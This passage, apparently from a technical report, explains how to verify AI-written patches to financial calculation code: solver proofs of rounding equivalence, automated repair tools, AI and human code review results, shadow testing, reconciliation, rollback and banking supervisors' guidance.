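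In April 2026, Blain had Claude Opus 4.7 translate 586 programs that Ironproof could already translate and prove. Ironproof's solver proved 520 of the AI translations equivalent, found errors in 38 by producing counterexamples, and could not decide the other 28. Most of the errors were in code by other people, where 30 of 94 translations had a counterexample.

| Type of error in the AI translations | Programs |
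|---|---|
| Wrong starting values or counts | 21 |
| Wrong conditions | 10 |
| Wrong arithmetic or number types | 7 |

The third group included lost decimal precision and operations in the wrong order. But the model of COBOL omitted rounding and truncation, so these figures do not measure how often the AI translations rounded incorrectly.

### Adding rounding to the formulas

If a solver ignores rounding, all four invoice patches become the same formula. The line patches multiply each amount by 0.1 and add the results, and the total patches do the same before rounding. For three lines of 1.05, all four give 0.315. The solver would therefore certify the patches as equivalent to one another and to the original program, which never rounds.

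To include half-up rounding, the developer can write the exact tax as a fraction of a cent, *n*/*d*, where *n* is zero or more and *d* is positive. Adding one half and taking the floor gives the rounded tax:

```
half-up(n/d) = floor(n/d + 1/2)
             = floor((2n + d) / (2d))
```

A net amount of 205 cents taxed at 10% gives 2050/100, or 20.5 cents. The formula becomes floor(4200/200), which is 21.

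For half-even rounding, the solver needs the whole-number quotient and the remainder. The quotient of 2050 divided by 100 is 20, and the remainder of 50 is exactly half of 100, so this is a tie. Because 20 is even, the result stays at 20. With Z3's Python library, the comparison takes only a few lines:

```python
from z3 import *

n = Int("n")                      # net total in cents
tax = 10 * n                      # tax in hundredths of a cent

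half_up = (2 * tax + 100) / 200   # "/" takes the floor here
q, r = tax / 100, tax % 100
half_even = If(Or(r > 50, And(r == 50, q % 2 == 1)), q + 1, q)

solve(n >= 0, half_up != half_even)
```

The solver can return any total in the series 5, 25, 45 and so on, including 205. If exact fractions replaced the two rounding formulas, it would report that no such total exists.

The result depends on the tax rate and the number of lines:

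| Patches compared | Permitted invoices | Do they ever differ? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total half-up and total truncated | Any total, 10% tax | Yes | 206 cents: 21 and 20 |
| Total half-up and total half-even | Any total, 10% tax | Yes | 205 cents: 21 and 20 |
| Total half-up and total half-even | Any total, 20% tax | No | |
| Total half-up and line half-up | One line, 10% tax | No | |
| Total half-up and line half-up | Two lines, 10% tax | Yes | 104 and 104 cents: 21 and 20 |

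The solver can therefore help when a planted fault survives mutation testing. If it finds a counterexample, the suite needs another test. If it proves the two versions equivalent, as it does for half-up and half-even rounding at a 20% tax rate, no test at that rate could tell them apart.

The half-up formula is correct only for amounts of zero or more. On a credit note for −205 cents, the exact tax is −20.5 cents. The shop's rule rounds ties away from zero, to −21, but the formula gives −20. The developer should round the absolute value of the tax and then restore the minus sign. A proof that covers only positive totals would not reveal this mistake.

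The number of lines can also cause difficulty when a patch rounds each line, because it then needs a symbol for every line instead of one for the total. The developer can still easily check invoices of two, five or twenty lines. To cover every possible number, someone has to find a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the program processes another line, and this can be harder than writing the patch.

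### Proving that a patch preserves correct behaviour

A patch that fixes a bug has to change some results, so it cannot be equivalent to the old program on every input. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, distinguish three standards:

| Standard | When the old and new versions must agree |
|---|---|
| Full equivalence | On every input, including those that trigger the bug |
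| Partial equivalence | On every input for which the old version finishes |
| Conditional equivalence | On every input for which the old version was already correct |

The third standard suits most repairs. The shop's old invoice program never rounded, so its result was correct whenever the exact tax was a whole number of cents. Two lines of 1.05 have an exact tax of 0.21, and the patch should preserve that result. The patch that rounds each line half-up returns 0.22 and the one that rounds each line half-even returns 0.20, so a solver could reject both without knowing the shop's rounding rule.

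The patch that truncates the total would pass a check for conditional equivalence, because it never changes an amount already in whole cents and the check places no requirement on other amounts. For those other amounts, the developer still has to compare the patch with the written rule.

Proving even this much about a large program takes a lot of computation if the tool has to re-examine every function at each call. Charalambous and colleagues replace the old version of a function with a formal contract, which needs to cover only the results that the calling code uses. If a sales report uses an invoice's net total but not its tax, the contract can specify only the net total. A patch that corrects only the tax then cannot cause a false alarm about the report.

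A language model proposes the contract, and a verification tool checks it against the old function. The tool rejects a wrong contract, so the proof does not depend on the model being right. On EqBench-C, a set of paired C programs, the system never proved two programs equivalent when they behaved differently. It also revealed nine pairs that the set's creators had wrongly labelled as equivalent. However, the system considers only inputs for which both versions finish, so it can miss a patch that makes the program run forever.

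### Repair guided by stated properties

A repair tool can also use a property to reject bad patches as it generates them. *Property-Based Automated Repair of DeFi Protocols* (Tolmach, Li and Lin, 2022) describes DeFinery, an early tool that does this. The user supplies a smart contract, a property it should satisfy and a sequence of calls that violates the property.

One example was a token whose holders could create money by paying themselves. Suppose someone with 100 tokens sends 30 to their own account. The program reads the sender's and recipient's balances as 100 each, writes 70 for the sender and then writes 130 for the recipient. Both are the same account, so the second write replaces the first and the holder ends up with 130. This violates the property that a transfer should not change the sum of the balances. An attacker used this fault to take $8 million.

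A patch that blocked all transfers would satisfy that property but make the token useless, so DeFinery also requires conditional equivalence, meaning the patched contract must behave like the original on every input that did not trigger the bug. DeFinery makes small random changes to the code, discards those that fail a few quick tests, and gives the promising ones to a solver. For the token, it added a check that the sender and recipient are different.

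DeFinery repaired all nine contracts in the experiment, in 53 seconds on average. One was a version of Uranium, an exchange that lost $50 million because of a wrong constant. After a trade, the exchange was supposed to check that the product of its two token reserves had not fallen. In the researchers' version, the code multiplied the old product by 10² instead of 100², so the check required only a hundredth of the correct amount. Tolmach and colleagues had to simplify some contracts before DeFinery could process them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tool would handle complete financial systems.

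The property also has to be strong enough to exclude wrong patches. If the shop supplied only its line-splitting and half-cent properties, a repair tool could still produce a patch that rounds the total half-even. To exclude that patch, the shop would have to give the tool the half-up formula.

*PathFix* (He, Wang and Sun, 2025) compares the faulty program with a reference program that defines the correct behaviour, and finds the paths through the code that give different results. It then works backwards from each correct result to derive what the repaired code must do, generates a patch and checks that paths which worked before still work. A language model helps to exclude impossible paths, summarise the conditions and write the patch.

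The researchers tested PathFix on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs that each contain one bug.

| Method | Fixed | Plausible but wrong | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| PathFix without a language model | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| PathFix with a language model | 37 | 0 | 3 |

PathFix also fixed ten real bugs in command-line tools in a total of 27 minutes. A second correct program is easy to find for the classic algorithms in QuixBugs, such as sorting, but a company may have no correct reference for its billing rules. If the shop's old accounting package were the reference, PathFix would treat the correct patch as faulty.

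Some systems give a language model more freedom to write the patch, but accept it only after a proof. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) uses Dafny, a language in which developers write a function's requirements beside its code. The system finds a suspicious line and asks a model to replace it. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the repaired function meets its requirements. If the proof fails, the model gets up to three attempts.

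Checking a formula on a few inputs takes less work than proving it but can miss faults that a proof would find. *VerifiQuant* (2026) describes a system for financial calculations that compares a repair with a stated algebraic relation on five sampled inputs. In an audit of its repair rules, ten patches that changed nothing passed because none of the five inputs reached the code that needed repair. The paper acknowledges that a wrong patch would also pass if the relation were wrong in the same way. A proof would not catch this error, because the solver would check the patch against the same wrong relation.

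### What a proof costs

Running the solver may be quick. For half of the programs that Ironproof proved, the equivalence check took less than a millisecond, and the slowest took 36 seconds. Converting the largest program into formulas took longer, almost five minutes.

Making a real program suitable for proof is the larger task. Blain tried Ironproof on 75 programs from two public examples of business software, and it could not fully represent any of them. It could represent only one of their 712 paragraphs (named blocks of COBOL code), which contained a single statement. Databases, text fields and connections to other systems were among the main obstacles.

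Froimovich, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, also call formal equivalence proofs impractical for checking the output of IBM's AI tool that translates COBOL into Java. This is because no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and COBOL and Java differ so much that existing tools cannot easily compare them. IBM instead combines automatic checks of specific features with language models that assess the whole translation. The models examine more of the translation than the automatic checks do, but they make more mistakes.

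Proofs work on a larger scale when all the problems have a similar mathematical form. *ORSMT* (2026) applied a solver to optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. Language models wrote a mathematical description and a program for each problem, and the solver checked whether the two were equivalent. Across 18,204 outputs, it proved 7,867 pairs equivalent and 1,905 different. Many of the others lacked a usable program or description. Even an equivalent pair can solve the wrong problem, because the solver compares the program with the model's description, not with the user's original request.

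A company can reduce the work of proving a calculation by separating it from the rest of the program. The shop's tax function needs only a list of amounts and a rate. Another part of the program can read the database and choose the rate for the delivery date, and developers can cover that part with ordinary tests.

A developer may be able to check a calculation this small without a solver, because there are only about a million possible totals up to 10,000.00. A computer can run the tax function on every one and compare the results with the half-up formula. This checks the Python code itself, so it avoids the gap between model and program that Blain found. But two lines of up to 10,000.00 each have about a trillion combinations, which a solver can cover with two symbolic variables.

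If the shop uses a solver, it should also run the real program on many generated invoices to check that the solver's formulas match the program. Trail of Bits recommends concentrating this testing on the parts that a proof simplifies or leaves out. For the shop, those would include refunds, invoices with more lines than the proof covered, and the conversion of prices from text or floating-point numbers.

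## Reviewing, releasing and monitoring the patch

After a patch passes good tests, someone still has to decide whether to accept it. Once the company releases it, any remaining mistake affects customers, so the company also needs a way to notice and correct wrong amounts.

### AI reviewers

Many teams have a second AI model review each patch before merging it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how many wrong patches such a reviewer catches. They chose 90 AI-written patches for Django that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and their own check of every patch.

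Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models had the bug report and the patched code, and they could run commands and write their own tests. They could not see the developers' fix or the tests used to classify the patches. They were told to reject a patch only if it did not meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

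| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
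| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, though for Sonnet the difference could be due to chance. Opus barely improved beyond medium effort. At low effort, it accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

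The reviews are cheap, but they improve the accepted patches only modestly. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, a company that accepts everything gets 83% correct patches. Filtering with Opus at high effort would raise this to 91%. Adding another model from the same family helps less than it might, because the models miss many of the same patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort stopped 29 and Haiku at high effort stopped 27, but 22 of these were the same, so together they would have stopped 34.

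Rejecting correct patches is also a problem. Wu and colleagues describe PATCH-SIM, an older automatic filter. In a test with ten repair tools, it reduced the number of correct top-ranked patches from 176 to 127. The Claude reviewers rejected correct patches less often, and in 18 of their 27 false alarms they described a real defect that the developers' own fix also had.

The reviewers may also have been right to accept some of the patches counted as wrong. For 32 of the 55, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Another 14 were unclear, and three had no failing test because the researchers had found the error by reading the code. The bug report clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate. A Claude model made these judgments about the bug reports, and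 no person checked them. Without the 32 disputed patches, the advantage of high effort over low no longer met the study's statistical standard for any model.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect. The shop should read the comments on accepted patches too. If a review of an accepted patch mentions that the program rounds each line separately, someone who knows the rounding rule should check the patch. Rejections are usually easy to check, since 216 of 232 included a specific input and its result, or a command and its output.

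Opus may also have accepted some patches because they resembled developers' fixes it had memorized. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it could fully reproduce from memory, compared with 31% for other bugs, although the bugs with memorized fixes may simply have been harder to review. Memorization may matter less for a company's private code.

Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose tool puts every change through an AI review, but their results are unfavorable to that method. The researchers also reclassified 11 patches after the reviews. Under the original classification, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches. The experiment used no billing code, and the models had only a bug report to work from, not a written accounting rule.

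### Human reviewers

People may stop looking closely at work that is usually right. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about this "automation complacency", though their concern is not a measured error rate.

Reviewers' workload is also growing. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request. Yadav (2026) argues in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that banks and payment processors can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability, so they need new ways to verify changes.

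In the Catala experiment, most of the law students who were willing to certify a tax program had missed its planted error. Professional developers can miss errors too. In the study of 189 patches that Wu and colleagues describe, the majority verdict usually agreed with the original classification, but generated tests later exposed errors in several patches that people had accepted. None of these reviewers was checking AI-written changes to billing code, so their error rates may not apply to such changes.

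A company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by occasionally adding a patch it knows is wrong to the review queue. The shop could submit the line half-up patch, record whether anyone objects, and withdraw it before release. This may also keep reviewers alert. But even reviewers who caught all ten planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

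A reviewer who knows the financial rule can catch mistakes that look fine to a programmer. The line half-up patch uses exact decimals, names its rounding mode and applies the right tax rate, so a programmer has little reason to reject it, but the shop's accountant knows that the shop rounds once per invoice rather than on each line.

The accountant can check the patch without reading the code. The developer can supply a few invoices, and the accountant can work out the tax before seeing what the patch charges. For two lines of 1.04, the accountant gets 0.21 and the line half-up patch gives 0.20. An accountant who saw the 0.20 first might approve it as close enough.

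The programmer still has to review the code, because checking a few invoices won't reveal every technical mistake. For example, a programmer can spot the mistake of converting prices from floating-point numbers to decimals before it shows up on an invoice.

### An acceptance record

An approval alone tells a later reader little about what anyone checked. Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of evidence for each decision about a patch. A short record for the shop's correct patch could look like this:

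| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where did the tests come from, and who saw them? | A developer wrote the 1.04 test from the complaint, and the agent used it. The accountant chose four more invoices before the repair began. The agent saw neither these invoices nor their results. |
| What behaviour do they cover? | Invoices at 10% tax with one to three lines, including ties. They do not cover discounts, refunds or rate changes. |
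| Who set the expected values? | Using the written rule, the accountant calculated 0.21 for one line of 2.05, 0.21 for two of 1.04, 0.32 for three of 1.05 and 0.41 for two of 2.05. |
| Did the tests run properly? | All of them ran on the final version, with none skipped. As a check, the developer also ran them on the line half-up patch, which failed three of the accountant's four. |
| How did the shop settle doubts? | An invoice with no lines caused an error. The rule requires a tax of 0.00, so the developer corrected the code that calls the function and added a test. |

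Suppose the agent's first attempt had failed an accounting test on two invoice lines of 1.04. Even if the developer had told the agent only that an accounting test had failed, that test would no longer count as unseen, so the accountant would have to choose new invoices for the final check.

Strong evidence in one row does not make up for weak evidence in another, so the entry on behaviour should state what the tests don't cover as well as what they do. The shop could have the accountant check every credit note by hand until it has tests for refunds.

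Nobody has yet measured whether such records reduce errors, or how much review time they take. Wu and colleagues suggest a team might reserve its more resource-intensive checks for high-risk changes. The shop could require the record only when a patch changes an amount, a rate or a unit.

### Running the old and new code side by side

Before the new code charges anyone, the company can run it alongside the old code. Both versions process each real transaction, but customers receive only the old version's result. The company stores both amounts and compares them. This form of differential testing can cover combinations that nobody thought to test, because it uses real transactions.

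An early tool called Itzal applied this idea to automatically generated patches. It copied the requests that a running Java program received and sent them to patched versions in isolation. In *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation*, Durieux, Hamadi and Monperrus (2016) planted 16 faults in three online shop programs and tested 80 generated patches. They used simulated customer traffic, with 124 requests for each program, rather than real production traffic.

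The researchers compared the old and new versions in four ways:

| What they compared | Patches flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Status code, which indicates success or an error | 16 |
| Content of the web page | 42 |
| Methods executed | 39 |
| Blocks of code executed | 42 |

Manual inspection found 16 wrong patches that had passed all four comparisons because the simulated customers had never made a request that triggered the faults. The comparisons also flagged six correct patches because of random differences, such as a letter missing from a page. A company comparing invoices can avoid many such false alarms by comparing the stored amounts instead of whole pages.

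Durieux and colleagues also tried Itzal on a real bug that crashed a shop's shipping-cost calculation. It produced 120 patches that stopped the crash, and all of them passed the checks run with simulated traffic. Some could still have charged the wrong shipping cost on an order that wasn't in the simulation.

Itzal flagged any result that differed from the old program's on a request the old program had handled without an error. That rule doesn't work for a patch that corrects an amount, because some results have to change. The shop should write down the expected changes before comparing results. Its old program never rounded the tax, so the new tax on each invoice should be the old tax rounded half-up to the cent. The shop can calculate that separately and investigate any invoice that doesn't match.

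The comparison should run until it has covered the important cases, not just for a fixed number of days. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one single-line invoice on which half-up and half-even rounding differ, the shop needs about 59 invoices at a 10% tax rate and about 600 at 19%, assuming the last two digits of its prices are evenly spread. Real prices are less even, so the shop should count the ties in its data and add invented invoices if there are none.

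It can also replay a year of old invoices, which would include seasonal discounts and returns that a week of new sales might miss. The copy needs its own database and must not send emails or take payments. Itzal gave its copies read-only access to the live data. This kept the data safe, but Itzal could not repair code that changes stored records, as billing programs routinely do.

### Reconciling totals

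Reconciliation means checking that figures match when they should. The total tax on the shop's invoices should equal the tax in its accounts, to the cent. But both figures may come from the same faulty function, so the shop also needs to use the original prices to calculate the tax independently.

Totals can also match when individual invoices are wrong. The line half-up patch charges a cent too much on one of these invoices and a cent too little on the other:

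| Invoice | Correct tax | Line half-up |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Two lines of 1.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The shop therefore has to compare each invoice as well as the total. On 10,000 three-line invoices with evenly spread prices, this patch would overcharge about 2,200 customers and undercharge about 1,200, by a cent each, but the total would be wrong by only about 10.00.

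Totals are still useful for spotting a steady drift. The exact tax is 10% of net sales, so the shop can subtract it from the tax charged without looking at individual invoices. Even correct rounding leaves a small difference, because half-up rounding raises every tie. Over the same 10,000 invoices, the average results would be:

| Patch | Tax charged minus exact tax |
|---|---|
| Total half-up (correct) | +5.00 |
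| Line half-up | +15.00 |
| Line half-even | 0.00 |
| Total half-even | 0.00 |
| Total truncated | −45.00 |

Chance would usually change these figures by no more than about 1.00. A monthly difference near zero would be a warning that the program might be rounding half-even. The shop should work out the expected drift from its own past sales, because a popular item priced at 1.05 would produce many more ties than evenly spread prices.

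### Limits on implausible values

Reconciliation finds errors after the program has issued the invoices. A limit can stop some of them earlier by holding any transaction whose result is outside a set range. For example, the shop could run its half-cent test on every invoice and hold any that fail, which would let through only wrongly rounded ties.

Inputs need their own limits. If someone entered a tax rate of 1% instead of 10%, and the program and the limit were both calculated using that rate, every invoice would pass. The shop could accept only tax rates on a list the accountant maintains. It could also hold any price that had changed by more than half since the previous day, the kind of check Moonwell lacked.

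A tight limit will sometimes hold a correct transaction. A 60% clearance discount would trigger the price limit, and staff who see such warnings every day may approve them without checking. The shop could enter planned sales in advance so that the remaining warnings are worth checking.

Before the release, the company also has to decide what happens while a transaction waits, since the safest response depends on the service. A shop can usually send an invoice an hour late, but a lending system can't wait as easily because the value of its collateral may be falling. Using the last accepted price would keep the system running, but it could allow new loans against collateral that has lost its value.

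### Reversal and repayment

The shop should keep the old version ready to run and decide who may switch back to it. A business can avoid a delay like Moonwell's five-day wait by giving someone emergency authority and practising the switch before release. Switching back would restore the original bug, so the shop's invoices would again show tax with three decimals. The shop might accept that for a day if the new version was charging the wrong tax.

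Switching back does not correct invoices that customers have already received. The shop can find the incorrect ones by recalculating the tax and listing the differences, but only if it stored each invoice's prices, tax rate and program version.

Suppose the line half-up patch had produced the 10,000 three-line invoices. The shop would owe overcharged customers about 22.00 in total, while others would have paid about 12.00 too little. Setting aside the net 10.00 would not cover the refunds, because the customers who overpaid are not the ones who underpaid. Sending 2,200 one-cent payments would cost far more than the refunds themselves, so the shop might add the credit to each overcharged customer's next invoice. The accountant would have to check whether the law allows that, whether the shop may collect the missing tax and whether it needs to correct its tax return.

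The correction should be a fixed credit of 0.01. If a developer entered it as a returned item, the program would calculate tax on the credit and could introduce another rounding error.

### What bank supervisors require

Banks in the European Union must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets rules for financial companies' computer systems. *Orientierungshilfe KI*, guidance from Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, dated 18 December 2025, explains how these rules apply to AI. In principle, the same rules apply to code written by people and by machines. They also apply when staff outside the IT department build an application with an AI assistant.

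Before putting a program into use, the company must check its source code with static analysis (without running the code) and dynamic tests (by running it). The amount of testing must match the importance of the business process. For changes to AI systems, BaFin describes a strict process that includes an independent review, documented tests and a fallback procedure. Because BaFin bases this process on an EU standard for computer systems and treats AI systems like other systems, a bank should probably expect the same requirements for an AI-written patch to ordinary billing software. An acceptance record and a tested procedure for restoring the old version would provide much of the evidence that the bank followed the process.

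BaFin is specifically concerned that machine-written code may call AI functions the user does not know about. A summary by the law firm Jones Day, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), mentions hidden dependencies and security vulnerabilities. Wrong amounts would come under the general testing rules instead.

US guidance is much less direct. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies on 17 April, covers models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, so it would not cover a tax calculation like the shop's. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for anything outside its scope. A bank will not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance,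 but supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices.

The revised model risk guidance for banks would presumably apply to a statistical model that predicts loan losses, whether a person or a tool wrote the latest change to its code. But Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the revision drops the detailed discussion of verifying computer code and of parallel outcomes analysis, which compares the original and adjusted models' results with what happened. Under the revision, reviewers still need expertise, independence and enough authority to get something changed. That standard would also suit a billing patch, and an accountant whom the developers can overrule would not meet it.

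*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that US examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June. An association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The rules may also change. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. For now, a US bank may have to justify its checks on AI-written code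 to an examiner even though federal model-risk guidance doesn't cover AI agents.
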